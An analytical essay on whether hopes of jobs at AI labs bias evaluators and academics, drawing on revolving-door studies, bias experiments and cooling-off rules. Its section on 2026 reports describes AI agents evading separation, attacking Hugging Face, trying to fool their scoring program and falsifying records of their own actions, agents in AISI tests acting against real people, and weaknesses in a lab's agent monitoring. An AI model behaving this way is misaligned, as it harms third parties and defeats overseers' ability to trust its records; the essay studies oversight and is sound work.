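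In an earlier count, GAO found 2,435 former officials at 52 contractors in 2006 and estimated that at least 422 could have been working on contracts related to their former agencies. At least nine could have been working on contracts they had once overseen. This count and the later one cover different numbers of companies, so they can't show whether such moves have become more common. Even the nine might have treated their future employers fairly while they were in government.

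GAO also mentions that only a handful of former defence staff had reportedly broken the rules on later employment in the previous decade. In one of its examples, from 2017, a product manager was looking for a job at Amazon while working on a large cloud-computing contract for the defence department. The department's inspector general found that he had hidden his job talks and lied about them, and referred the matter for prosecution, but the Justice Department declined to take the case. The small number of known violations could mean that officials rarely break the rules, or that investigators usually lack the evidence to prove it.

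### Which of these jobs is most like testing AI?

Druyun's conviction and later admissions prove that a senior official can favour a company she wants to join, but a single case can't show how often this happens. Counts like GAO's show how many people had an opportunity, but not what they did with it. Only the patent data allow an estimate of how much officials favour future employers on average, and even with those data nobody could tell which eight of an examiner's 75 approvals were undeserved.

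Of these jobs, bank supervision is the most like the work of a government AI institute. In both, a fairly small group of experts examines a complicated company, partly from confidential records, and may tell the company far more than it tells the public. But bank supervisors can give orders, while an institute that tests models by agreement with a lab needs the lab to keep cooperating. The institute's staff therefore probably have more reason than bank supervisors to avoid a quarrel, whatever their career plans.

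Defence procurement is closer to AI evaluation in one respect, which is that there are few possible employers. Druyun was negotiating about jobs with two companies and oversaw contracts with both. Patent examiners are similar to the institutes' junior staff in that many have scientific training, stay only a few years and could earn more elsewhere.

The strongest evidence comes from patents, where researchers can see a million decisions, and the weakest from bank supervision, where most decisions are secret. I expect the direction of the patent result to carry over to AI testing more readily than its size. Patent examiners had wide discretion, light supervision and a good idea of who might hire them, and at least the first and last are probably true of AI testers. But an AI tester who misses a dangerous ability in a famous model could become notorious, while a patent examiner who approves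 a weak application has little to fear.

Repeating the patent study at an AI institute would be very difficult. Even if the institute assigned testers to labs at random, a researcher would need roughly 500 yes-or-no judgements about testers' future employers, and another 500 about other labs, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 67% and 75%. An institute that judges a few dozen models a year would take decades to make that many.

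## Experiments on whether an interest biases professional judgement

Darleen Druyun knew that she was doing Boeing favours. Career data can't show whether the patent examiners who went easy on a future employer knew it too, or thought they were being fair. Nor can it completely rule out that some examiners wanted to work at a firm because they already admired it. Experiments can address both problems. If researchers assign an interest in the outcome at random, it can't result from a participant's opinions. If they also pay for accuracy, participants who know they are biased have a reason to correct for it.

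### Auditors and advisers

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) had 139 professional auditors each read five cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Nine later withdrew their answers. Half the auditors imagined that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the second.

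The eight-point gap is modest, but these auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. They had all recently left Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The client was also imaginary, so they gained nothing by pleasing it.

The next experiment put 112 paid volunteers in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. Each adviser first commented on their client's proposed valuation in a report that both sides saw. The advisers then gave the experimenter private estimates of the company's value, and were told to be as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an adviser whose estimate came within $3 million of that earned a $3 bonus.

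The sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. When asked how much their role had shifted their estimates, the sellers' advisers guessed that it had raised them by $0.89 million, and the buyers' advisers guessed that it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. The advisers suspected that they were biased but underestimated how much, since their guesses add up to only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap.

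A third experiment with another 112 people produced a gap of $5.2 million, even though every adviser received a fixed fee. This time 57% of the advisers bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were that close.

These advisers had spoken for one side before they gave a private opinion, and some may just have wanted to stay consistent. AI evaluators aren't asked to argue a lab's case first, so the gap might be smaller for them.

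### Forensic experts who thought the case was real

American courts often rely on psychologists to judge how dangerous an offender is, and each side can hire its own. In real cases, the experts' opinions tend to favour the side that hired them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) lists several possible reasons. Working for one side may bias the experts, but lawyers may also choose experts who already agree with them, and experts may choose which side to work for.

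Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, used deception to isolate the effect of working for one side. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, they offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in return for coming back three weeks later to score case files for pay. Of the 118 who took the training, 108 came back. A retired lawyer spent about 15 minutes with them, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. The experts all scored the same three sex offenders, using files from real cases. Only four guessed that the job was fake.

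The experts used two standard tools. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) requires judgements about personality, such as whether the offender feels remorse. The Static-99R is based mostly on facts, such as the offender's age and earlier convictions.

On the PCL-R, the prosecution's experts scored all three offenders about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did. Murrie and Boccaccini also compared every possible pair of opposing experts. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher, which ordinary disagreement should produce less than 3% of the time. A gap that large can decide whether an offender reaches 30, the score that usually marks someone as dangerous. On the Static-99R, comparably large gaps appeared in 18% to 20% of pairs.

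The largest difference between the prosecution and defence experts' average scores was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the two groups' averages were the same.

Palo Alto University attributes the stronger effect on the PCL-R to its reliance on clinical inference, particularly about emotions and behaviour towards other people. Two experts can honestly disagree about remorse after reading the same file, whereas a conviction is something they can look up. This is the natural explanation, but the comparison doesn't quite prove it because the tools also differ in what they measure.

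Experts have some choice in how they present even a factual score. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, surveyed 109 experts and found that how they reported and interpreted scores differed according to the side they usually worked for. Because this was a survey, the experts' existing opinions might explain the difference.

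Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to this kind of bias. Murrie told Pacific Standard that "basically everybody thought it was somebody who was unlike them." Public-sector experts named private practitioners, and older experts named younger ones.

Experts' own opinions are also related to which side they will work for. Neal surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death-penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 who would work for anyone. Similarly, if an AI evaluator already trusts a lab, the prospect of a job there could bias them further in its favour.

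A more recent experiment produced weaker results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous case of alleged child abuse. Those working for the accused rated the allegation's credibility at about 20 out of 100 on average, compared with about 27 for those working for the alleged victim's lawyer. This difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.060), while a difference in which evidence they found most compelling just reached it (p = 0.047). The two effects were almost the same size, so it would be a mistake to treat only one as real.

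The participants had also read a letter setting out their side's view of the case, which could have influenced them regardless of who was paying. Otzipka and Volbert mention two earlier teams that used identical letters, only one of which found the bias. Working for one side can bias an expert, but evidently doesn't always.

### Experiments closer to a job offer

The firm under inspection did not offer the inspector a job in any of these experiments. The second experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman came closest, by testing different kinds of pay. One group of advisers received a flat $9, and another earned more if their client got a better price. A third group received $3 plus the chance of "future business", a payment of up to $10 that the client could award at the end.

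The hope of future business changed what advisers told their clients. Only 17% of advisers with that hope endorsed the client's valuation without suggesting changes, compared with 50% of those on a flat fee, and two-thirds of their suggestions were for a more extreme price. But the kind of pay did not significantly affect the bias in advisers' private estimates. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman concluded that answering to a client had influenced private beliefs more than money had. They may be right, but they had only about nine advisers on each side under each kind of pay, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

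Accounting researchers have studied job offers from clients, but often by asking other people how the offers look. Wilson, in *Client-To-Auditor Employment Offers and Auditor Independence in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era*, asked 96 amateur investors how independent an audit seemed when the client had offered a job to a member of the audit team. Their answers reflect public trust and can't show whether the offer changed the auditor's judgement. *CPAs' employment with former audit clients and auditor independence* describes earlier research on accountants who join former clients as scarce, with mixed results.

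A survey of 359 auditors, *Unlocking auditors' perceived external employability*, found that those who felt more employable elsewhere reported more professional scepticism and fewer habits that could lower the quality of an audit. This fits the skill account, but the results are self-reported. Someone with many possible employers also has less to lose by annoying one of them, which is less true of an evaluator who wants to work at one of a handful of labs.

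An experiment on AI evaluators would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could give all the evaluators the same test results, tell a random half that the lab was hiring people with their skills, and have strangers rate how alarming each evaluator's report sounded. If the effect matched the largest one among the forensic experts, a study of about 46 evaluators would have an 80% chance of detecting it. An effect half that size would require about 175 evaluators, which might be difficult to find in such a small field.

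### How honest people reach a convenient answer

The usual explanation for these results is motivated reasoning, in which people unknowingly reason towards the conclusion they want. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes how people concentrate on evidence that supports that conclusion and, when they can't ignore evidence against it, examine that evidence more strictly.

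Ruth, the invented evaluator who hopes to work at the lab, could do this while following good practice. She reads the logs closely when the model breaks into a network, which is how she noticed the misplaced password, but when it fails she only records the failure. If a broken tool caused two of the failures, she would not find out. Every entry in her results would be defensible, but she would have checked only the model's successes for errors.

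Small concessions can also grow. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues imagine an auditor who lets a borderline practice pass one year, and the next year has to either excuse something slightly worse or admit to having been wrong. An evaluator who called a lab's safeguards "probably adequate" for one model would face the same problem if the next model had the same safeguards.

They also argue that people accept somebody else's biased proposal more readily than they make one themselves. If so, reviewing a lab's own risk report would be more open to bias than running a fresh test. But the experiment with the auditors does not support this. Some auditors valued the disputed items before seeing the company's figures and others afterwards, and the order made no significant difference.

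If the bias is unconscious, investigators won't find emails like the ones that exposed Druyun. In 2000, officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission looked for a message proving that consulting fees had corrupted an audit, and accounting firms pointed out that there wasn't one. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues replied that auditors who don't know they are biased would never write such a message. Their reply is reasonable, but it means that the lack of such messages can't count against their theory, so the case for it depends heavily on experiments.

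### Would it happen at work?

A $3 bonus in an experiment is a poor stand-in for the incentives of a career. Real auditors also risk lawsuits and disgrace, colleagues check their work, and their profession expects them to be objective. Critics of this research have argued that such pressures keep most professionals honest. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied to one of these critics, Nelson, in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*. Nelson wanted to trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it, but they thought that doing nothing was the greater risk. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman had therefore taken a public position years before they published their experiments, and motivated reasoning could affect them too.

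A different team ran the forensic experiment, which largely avoids the problem of low stakes because its participants believed their scores could help decide whether a man stayed locked up after his sentence ended. The temptation to skew their scores was also small. They earned $400 and had met the lawyer for 15 minutes, whereas a lab job could be worth more than a million dollars to someone like Ruth.

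The threat of punishment may do little to reduce bias. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues note that a lawsuit is distant and uncertain, while a client's displeasure is immediate. An accounting firm may also want an honest audit to protect its reputation, while the individual auditor hopes for a job with the client.

Review by colleagues can help, depending on who the colleagues are. People tend to shift towards an audience's opinions when they know what the audience wants. They become more self-critical when they must justify themselves to experts whom they respect and whose opinions they can't guess. Arthur Andersen had an internal group meant to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled it on Enron, the energy company whose collapse brought down Andersen.

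Professional values can also reduce bias. Zhou (2018), in *Counteracting the Directional Influence of Incentives on Auditor Judgment*, found that making auditors more conscious of their intrinsic motivation for the work counteracted the bias from incentives. This is encouraging, since many evaluators chose the work because they worry about AI. But someone who hopes to join a lab to make AI safer may feel no conflict between that motive and working at a lab.

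### Where AI evaluators have the most room for bias

The forensic results suggest that a prospective job would distort an AI evaluator's numerical scores less than the judgements around them. Once Ruth has committed to a plan and a program does the counting, hoping for a job can't change her scores much.

The choice of threat model, a description of who might cause harm and how, leaves much more room for judgement. Ruth tested whether the model could break into a network alone. She could instead have tested how much it would help a gang of experienced criminals, and no score can show which was the right question. Kalkar and colleagues say that frontier labs largely control what evaluators assess. If a lab picks the threat model, Ruth no longer makes that choice, but the lab's own interests shape the test.

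Bias can also affect how hard an evaluator tries to draw out a model's abilities, because one who hopes for a low score will probably be satisfied sooner. Ruth can report how many attempts she made, but not what else she would have tried if the result had disappointed her.

A structured procedure may not solve this, and filling in a form can reassure people without making them look harder. Otzipka and Volbert tested a method in which participants compared each piece of evidence against three competing explanations, but it didn't significantly reduce the bias. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* found that experienced auditors who used a checklist were more lenient towards aggressive accounting, especially if the company's management had hired them.

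A summary of overall risk most closely resembles the PCL-R. The evaluator has to combine test scores, opinions about safeguards and guesses about attackers into a phrase such as "low risk", and honest colleagues could disagree about each of these. Many readers will see only that phrase. Even those who look up the score depend on the comparison the evaluator chose. A score of nine break-ins out of forty looks alarming if the evaluator compares it with the previous model's three, but reassuring if the comparison is with a human expert's thirty.

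## Whether AI evaluators and academics have softened their findings

Nobody seems to have published a study, like those on rating analysts and patent examiners, that links AI evaluators' or academics' later jobs at labs to their earlier findings. As a result, nobody knows whether the hope of a lab job has softened any AI findings.

In November 2026 Kalkar and colleagues called for research on "when, why, and how" evaluators can be swayed, building on earlier studies of auditors. They mainly had political and ideological conflicts in mind, because they think disclosure and recusal can manage financial ones. The hope of a future job doesn't fit that division well, because it is a financial interest with no written record to disclose.

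### Company money and existing jobs

The best-known figures on academics are about money they have already received. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined whether 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had ever taken funding from a large technology company, as a student or later, or had worked for one, even as an intern or consultant. The 14 companies included Google and OpenAI, but also Samsung and Uber.

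Of the professors who could be classified, 84% had such a tie. Among those who had published on AI ethics or fairness, 32 of 33 (97%) did.

These percentages are uncertain because Abdalla and Abdalla couldn't classify 119 of the 267 professors. One grant was enough to show that a professor had a tie, but ruling out ties required information about funding, studies and past jobs. The overall share with ties could be anywhere from 47%, if none of the 119 had one, to 91%, if all of them did. For the ethics researchers, the range is 65% to 98%.

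Even the lowest of these figures is high, but they all describe past payments and jobs. A professor who was once an intern at Google may not want to work there again. Abdalla and Abdalla also didn't compare the conclusions of professors with and without ties, so their figures can't show that company money changed anyone's findings. The data stop in 2020, before Anthropic was founded.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a case that involves current jobs. Seventeen researchers had written an article arguing that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching AI policies. Five of them had company roles that the article didn't mention. One was vice president of AI research at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and Together.ai. In October 2024 the researchers added a note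 that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

Readers should have been told about the company roles, since the policies under discussion might affect several of these companies. But the omission doesn't show that the roles shaped the argument. Twelve other people signed the text, and Casper and colleagues quote politicians and academics who hold similar views. Casper and colleagues also had a position to defend, because they think demanding too much evidence delays useful regulation.

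The evidence closest to evaluators comes from a simulation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* used language models to play the strategy teams of six invented AI companies, along with their funders and a regulator, for 40 rounds. In one version, the evaluator depended on the companies for revenue. It sold them extra attempts at its tests, counted their best scores, and gave paying companies early information about how it would score new tests. The paper measured how far the published scores exceeded the satisfaction of the users whose needs best matched each test.

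That gap grew by 0.011 in one pair of runs and 0.008 in the other. The effect is small compared with the companies' starting abilities, which ranged from 0.08 to 0.55. The researchers say that two runs are enough to suggest the direction of the effect, but not its size.

The simulation measures dependence on revenue and provides almost no evidence about careers. Scores rose because companies could buy more attempts, much as someone who rolls a die ten times and reports only the best roll will almost always report a five or a six. An evaluator who hoped for a job at a lab would have to choose whether to be lenient, and the simulation didn't include that choice.

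### The harsh reports of 2026

Evaluators published a good deal in 2026 that embarrassed the labs, which suggests they were not afraid to offend possible employers.

In March, METR found previously unknown weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In August, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many of them had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them.

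The agents also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions. In roughly 7% of the records the investigators evaluated, an agent had falsified some parts. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the work.

AISI was just as direct about an accident in its own testing. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to the AISI statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. AISI counted 19 such actions and attributed 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5.

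AISI also said that it had found no resulting harm in the real world and that the test conditions didn't reflect how customers use Mythos 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Both points favour Anthropic, but they are also relevant, and an unbiased evaluator would probably have included them, as would one who wanted to please Anthropic. This is why softening is so hard to detect from a report's wording.

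The weight these reports deserve depends on what the evaluators could have kept quiet. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack before METR's investigators arrived. One target in AISI's case was an outside developer who had refused a malicious code contribution and could have talked about it. AISI also had an interest of its own, because its safeguards had failed and the model's behaviour was part of the explanation. Like the SEC lawyers whose cases were already in the newspapers, these evaluators would have taken a large risk by being lenient with the company.

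METR's work on the weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring may not be a better test of whether evaluators soften their findings, even though nobody outside the two organizations could have known about the weaknesses. Anthropic had invited METR to attack its systems, so finding flaws that its own staff had missed would have been one of the best ways for someone who wanted a job there to impress the company.

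METR found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim of very low risk from automated research. This is probably the finding that is hardest to reconcile with capture by the labs. No public scandal forced METR to reach it, and it contradicted a conclusion Anthropic had published.

Together, these reports are good evidence against strong capture, in which evaluators would never publish anything that a lab seriously disliked, but they can't rule out a milder bias. Suppose 50 of 100 reports ought to contain a serious criticism, and evaluators omit it or tone it down in ten of those 50. Those ten would look like reports on safer models. The public would still see 40 critical reports and might conclude that evaluators are fearless.

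Omitted tests are even harder to notice. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack didn't cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, or OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. Readers know this because METR listed both as outside the agreed scope, but they have no such list when an evaluator quietly decides not to run a test.

### What METR admitted about its drafting

The closest thing to direct evidence of softening is a footnote in the same METR report. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it also gave feedback, after which the investigators made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In the footnote, the investigators wrote that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew they might discourage labs from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident. They said these concerns "impacted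 judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive claims.

This admission is unusually frank, and people trying to hide a bias would be unlikely to publish it. It concerns METR's relations with labs and the future of voluntary investigations, not anyone's career, but it shows that worry about a lab's reaction can affect how evaluators write up a serious finding.

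Hoping for a job could influence the same judgement calls, and readers would be less likely to be warned about it. METR's investigators could discuss the organisation's relationship with OpenAI and agree on a footnote about it, but an investigator who hoped to work at OpenAI might not mention it even to colleagues.

The assurance about substantive claims deserves partial trust. In the experiments on advisers, people suspected that their role had biased them but greatly underestimated how much. METR's investigators may have judged their own case better, because they were consciously thinking about the problem and could check with each other.

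In a personal post that week, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "an absolutely wild incident" and "a major warning shot". The summary of the official report is drier, but that doesn't prove that OpenAI's feedback toned the report down, because people write more freely on their own blogs. If anything, the post suggests that this investigator wasn't very worried about annoying OpenAI.

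A lab's access terms can also lead to mild wording. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms for access" and did not blame the investigators. Measuring the effect of job hopes would require separating it from the effect of such terms.

### Academics can study something else

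An academic can avoid offending a lab without softening any findings, by choosing another subject. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (2023) uses Wilholt's term "preference bias" for a result that "unduly reflects the researchers' preference for it". That definition covers biased results but not the choice to leave a question unstudied.

In a hypothetical group of ten doctoral students who could each test a lab's safeguards, three hope to work at that lab and decide to study how to make models faster instead. The other seven publish accurate papers. A check of all ten theses for softened conclusions would find none, even though three of the safeguard tests never took place.

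There is some evidence about what AI researchers choose to study. Casper and colleagues describe a study by Birhane and others (2022) of the values expressed in 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019. The papers expressed values related to performance far more often than ethical principles or users' rights. Companies may have encouraged this, but many researchers like building systems that work well, and the earliest of these papers are older than any frontier lab.

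Hiring can change what universities study even if nobody there adjusts their work to please a lab. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), by Jurowetzki and others, warned that industry demand could leave fewer people to do public interest research. If a lab hires the academics who are best at testing its models, the university loses the tests they would have run.

Academics who join AI labs are also difficult to compare with those who stay in academia, because companies recruit talented researchers. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) cites a finding by Jurowetzki and others that scientists who moved to industry had an initial jump in citations. Academics who are about to join a lab may therefore differ from their colleagues in talent or interests. If they publish fewer papers on safety failures, that might only reflect the kind of work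 they do well.

Joint papers and internships probably give a student the most realistic prospect of a lab job, but there is little evidence on them. Abdalla and Abdalla found that all but one of the ethics workshops held between 2015 and 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had an organiser with a current or recent position at a large technology company. They also found that 10 of 17 opinion pieces on AI's social effects in *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to such a company. These findings show how closely academics and companies work together, but not whether the academics held anything back.

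Their data can't isolate the effect of internships because they counted internships together with other jobs. A better test would compare papers by the same student before and after an internship, since an internship makes a permanent job a more realistic hope. It would also need to compare these students with others who applied for the same internship and didn't get it, because people's interests change during a doctorate anyway.

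*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments about AI that companies, universities and others sent to American federal agencies. University commenters cited significantly more research and legal sources than businesses did in comments of equal length. The paper found little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through public comments alone.

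This finding is mildly reassuring about universities, but a comment can cite many papers without criticising anyone. The study also grouped commenters by where they worked, so it doesn't show whether those hoping for jobs at AI labs commented differently.

Silence is much harder to interpret. Abdalla and Abdalla thought the Vector Institute in Toronto, which received about a third of its money from industry, had stayed largely quiet about ethical problems its funders caused, but they accepted that the money might not be the reason. Other academics do criticise companies by name. Casper and colleagues, for example, faulted Microsoft for never publishing a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023.

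### How to run the missing study

A good study would begin with reports, not with people known to have joined a lab. Researchers would collect every assessment of a frontier model or a lab's safety practices over several years and track the careers of everyone who worked on them. Readers who didn't know the evaluators' names or later jobs would then decide whether each report contained a critical finding, such as a dangerous ability or an inadequate safeguard.

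Public documents would supply some of the career data. METR's August report names three investigators and describes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, as a Redwood Research employee on contract. METR now lists Greenblatt among its own technical staff. A researcher could spot a move to a lab the same way, but only at organisations that name their people. The names also don't show who chose the tests or wrote the conclusion.

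The study would have to compare evaluators who later joined a lab with evaluators who stayed, using reports on the same models. Otherwise, a mild report might just mean that the model was safe. It would also have to separate the future employer from its rivals, because the rating analysts' bias was confined to the firm they were about to join. With invented numbers, the share of reports containing a critical finding might look like this:

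| | Reports on the lab that later hired the movers | Reports on rival labs |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators who later moved | 44% | 56% |
| Evaluators who stayed | 48% | 50% |

The movers were 12 percentage points less likely to criticise their future employer than to criticise its rivals. The stayers showed a gap of two points on the same models, perhaps because that lab's models were a little safer. Subtracting this leaves 10 points of apparent favouritism.

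If each evaluator wrote equal numbers of reports on the two kinds of lab, the movers would still look slightly tougher overall, at 50% compared with 49%.

This comparison could still understate the bias, because some of the evaluators who stayed may also have hoped for a lab job and softened their reports. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking evaluators confidentially, at the time of each report, how much they would like to work at each lab. Some evaluators wouldn't answer honestly, but the answers would still be better than guessing who wanted a lab job from who left.

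Researchers would need the evaluators' plans and drafts to detect changed wording or dropped tests. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. Someone with both versions and the emails between METR and OpenAI could tell which changes OpenAI had demanded and which METR had made on its own.

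### How many reports it would take

The main obstacle is the number of reports. Suppose that evaluators without a job in prospect make a critical finding in 50% of their reports, and that the hope of a job lowers this to 40%. The usual approximation for comparing two groups gives:

reports per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 limits to 5% the risk of finding a change, in either direction, when there is none. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The middle term measures how much the results would vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the size of the fall. Halving the fall would therefore roughly quadruple the number of reports needed.

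The study would need about 770 reports, half of them by people who later took jobs at AI labs. METR's publication list for the four weeks from 22 September to 20 October 2026 includes two assessments of a specific company's model or report, both about Anthropic. At two a month, METR would take about 32 years to produce that many.

Those 770 reports would also have to be independent of one another, which is unlikely in a small field where the same people write several reports each. If each evaluator wrote five, and one person's reports were moderately alike (a correlation of 0.2), each group would need about 690 reports instead of 385.

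Comparing findings about the future employer with findings about its rivals requires even more reports. Each of the four percentages in the table above is subject to chance, so detecting a 10-point difference between the two gaps would take about 780 independent reports in each of the four groups, or roughly 3,100 in total.

A large bias would be much easier to detect. If the hope of a job cut the share of critical reports from 50% to 20%, about 36 reports per group would be enough for the simple comparison. Several evaluators and government institutes could probably collect that many within a few years by pooling their records, although finding 36 reports by people who later joined AI labs might take longer. Asking readers to score each report's severity from 0 to 100, instead of marking it as critical or not, would also provide more information per report.

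A small study could do harm if people misread it. With 20 reports in each group, researchers would miss a fall from 50% to 40% about nine times in ten. A lab or an evaluator could then cite the result as proof that job prospects make no difference.

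## Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period makes people who leave an oversight role wait before they can take certain jobs. A government or employer can impose one without proving that anyone softened a finding, which makes it attractive in a field where such proof might take decades. The hope is that people will value a job less if they have to wait a year for it, and so have less reason to write a mild report to get it. Whether this works depends heavily on the rule's details.

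### What a rule has to settle

The American rule for senior bank examiners is short but shows most of the choices involved in designing a cooling-off period. It dates from a 2004 law and, according to Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005), covers examiners at four federal agencies and the Federal Reserve Banks. eCFR's *One-Year Restriction on Post-Employment Activities of Senior Examiners* (2005) contains the version for one of those agencies, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

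The one-year cooling-off rule for bank examiners covers those who have continuing, broad and lead responsibility for a bank, deal with its staff routinely and spend a substantial part of their time on it. They must have held that role for at least two of their last twelve months at the agency. For a year after leaving, they can't accept pay from the bank, or from any company that controls it, as an employee, officer, director or consultant. The agency's chair can waive the rule for an individual. An examiner who breaks it risks a fine of up to $250,000, a ban from the industry of up to five years, or both. The rule doesn't provide pay during the wait.

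A junior examiner who did most of the work of examining a bank can therefore join it the day after leaving the regulator. So can a senior examiner who switched to examining a different bank a year before leaving, and any examiner can go straight to the bank's biggest competitor. Closing these gaps would mean restricting many more people, most of whom had done nothing wrong.

The American statute on company auditors restricts accounting firms rather than individual auditors, although Charnock and colleagues summarise it as a one-year bar on senior audit staff taking senior financial jobs at a client. An accounting firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officer worked on that company's audit for the same firm within the previous year. The auditor is free to take the job, but the company then has to find another accounting firm. The restriction doesn't apply when an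 auditor joins the client in a less senior post.

The main law for American officials in general is section 207 of title 18, which mostly restricts contact rather than employment. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, explain that officials above a certain base salary, $172,400 in 2021, can't contact their former agency on behalf of a new employer for a year after leaving. They can still work for a company the agency regulates and coach its staff on how to deal with the agency. Section 207 wouldn't have stopped Elizabeth Kelly from moving from the US AI Safety Institute to Anthropic, whatever her salary.

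The European Union's 2009 regulation on credit rating agencies bars an analyst from taking a key management position at a company within six months of rating it. Few analysts leave for jobs that senior, so most can move without waiting.

### Permission instead of a ban

Britain's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* come closest to addressing the problem in AI evaluation. Their first stated aim is to avoid reasonable concern that a civil servant was influenced "by the hope or expectation of future employment". They don't ban any particular job, but civil servants must apply for permission if, for example, they had official dealings with the new employer in their last two years of service or saw commercially sensitive information about its competitors.

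These conditions fit AISI's staff well, since they are civil servants. A tester who had worked on Claude would need permission to join Anthropic, and would probably need it to join OpenAI too, having seen Anthropic's secrets. The rules normally apply for one year after a junior official leaves and two years after a senior one. The tester's department could approve the move, delay it, or allow it on condition that the tester stayed out of certain work at the lab.

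The department decides these cases itself and publishes summaries only for senior staff, so the public might never know if AISI let a junior tester join a lab without a waiting period.

The government changed how these rules are supervised in October 2025. Thomas-Symonds (2025), the minister responsible, announced the closure of the committee that had advised on the most senior moves. The Civil Service Commission took over the committee's work on officials and also began to audit how departments handle junior staff. The commission's *Advising on exits* (2026) reported in April that the first audits had started. The audits probably matter more for AISI, because few of its testers are senior enough for the commission to consider individually.

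Enforcement is still the weak point. Former ministers who seriously breach the rules may have to repay their severance money, but the announcement included no such penalty for officials. In July 2026 another watchdog, the Ethics and Integrity Commission, was still urging the Cabinet Office to explore sanctions (Allott, 2026, *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*). The Civil Service Commission published its own review of the rules in November and recommended ways to modernise them.

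Suppose each of these rules applied to Ruth, the invented evaluator:

| Rule | Could Ruth join the lab she tested? | Could she join a rival lab? |
|---|---|---|
| US bank examiners | Not for a year | Yes, immediately |
| US company auditors | Yes, but if she took a top post the lab couldn't use her old organisation for a year | Yes, immediately |
| US senior officials | Yes, but she couldn't contact her old agency for the lab for a year | Yes, with the same limit |
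| EU rating analysts | Yes, except in top management for six months | Yes, immediately |
| UK civil servants | With permission, perhaps after a wait | With permission, if she knew the first lab's secrets |

Only the first and last of these could make her wait for an ordinary research job.

### What happened when governments adopted such rules

In the United States, state commissioners set the prices that utilities can charge, so a commissioner who hopes for a job at a utility might allow higher prices. Because states adopted revolving-door laws at different times, *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) could use difference-in-differences to compare electricity prices from 1960 to 1996 in states that had passed a law with prices in states that hadn't.

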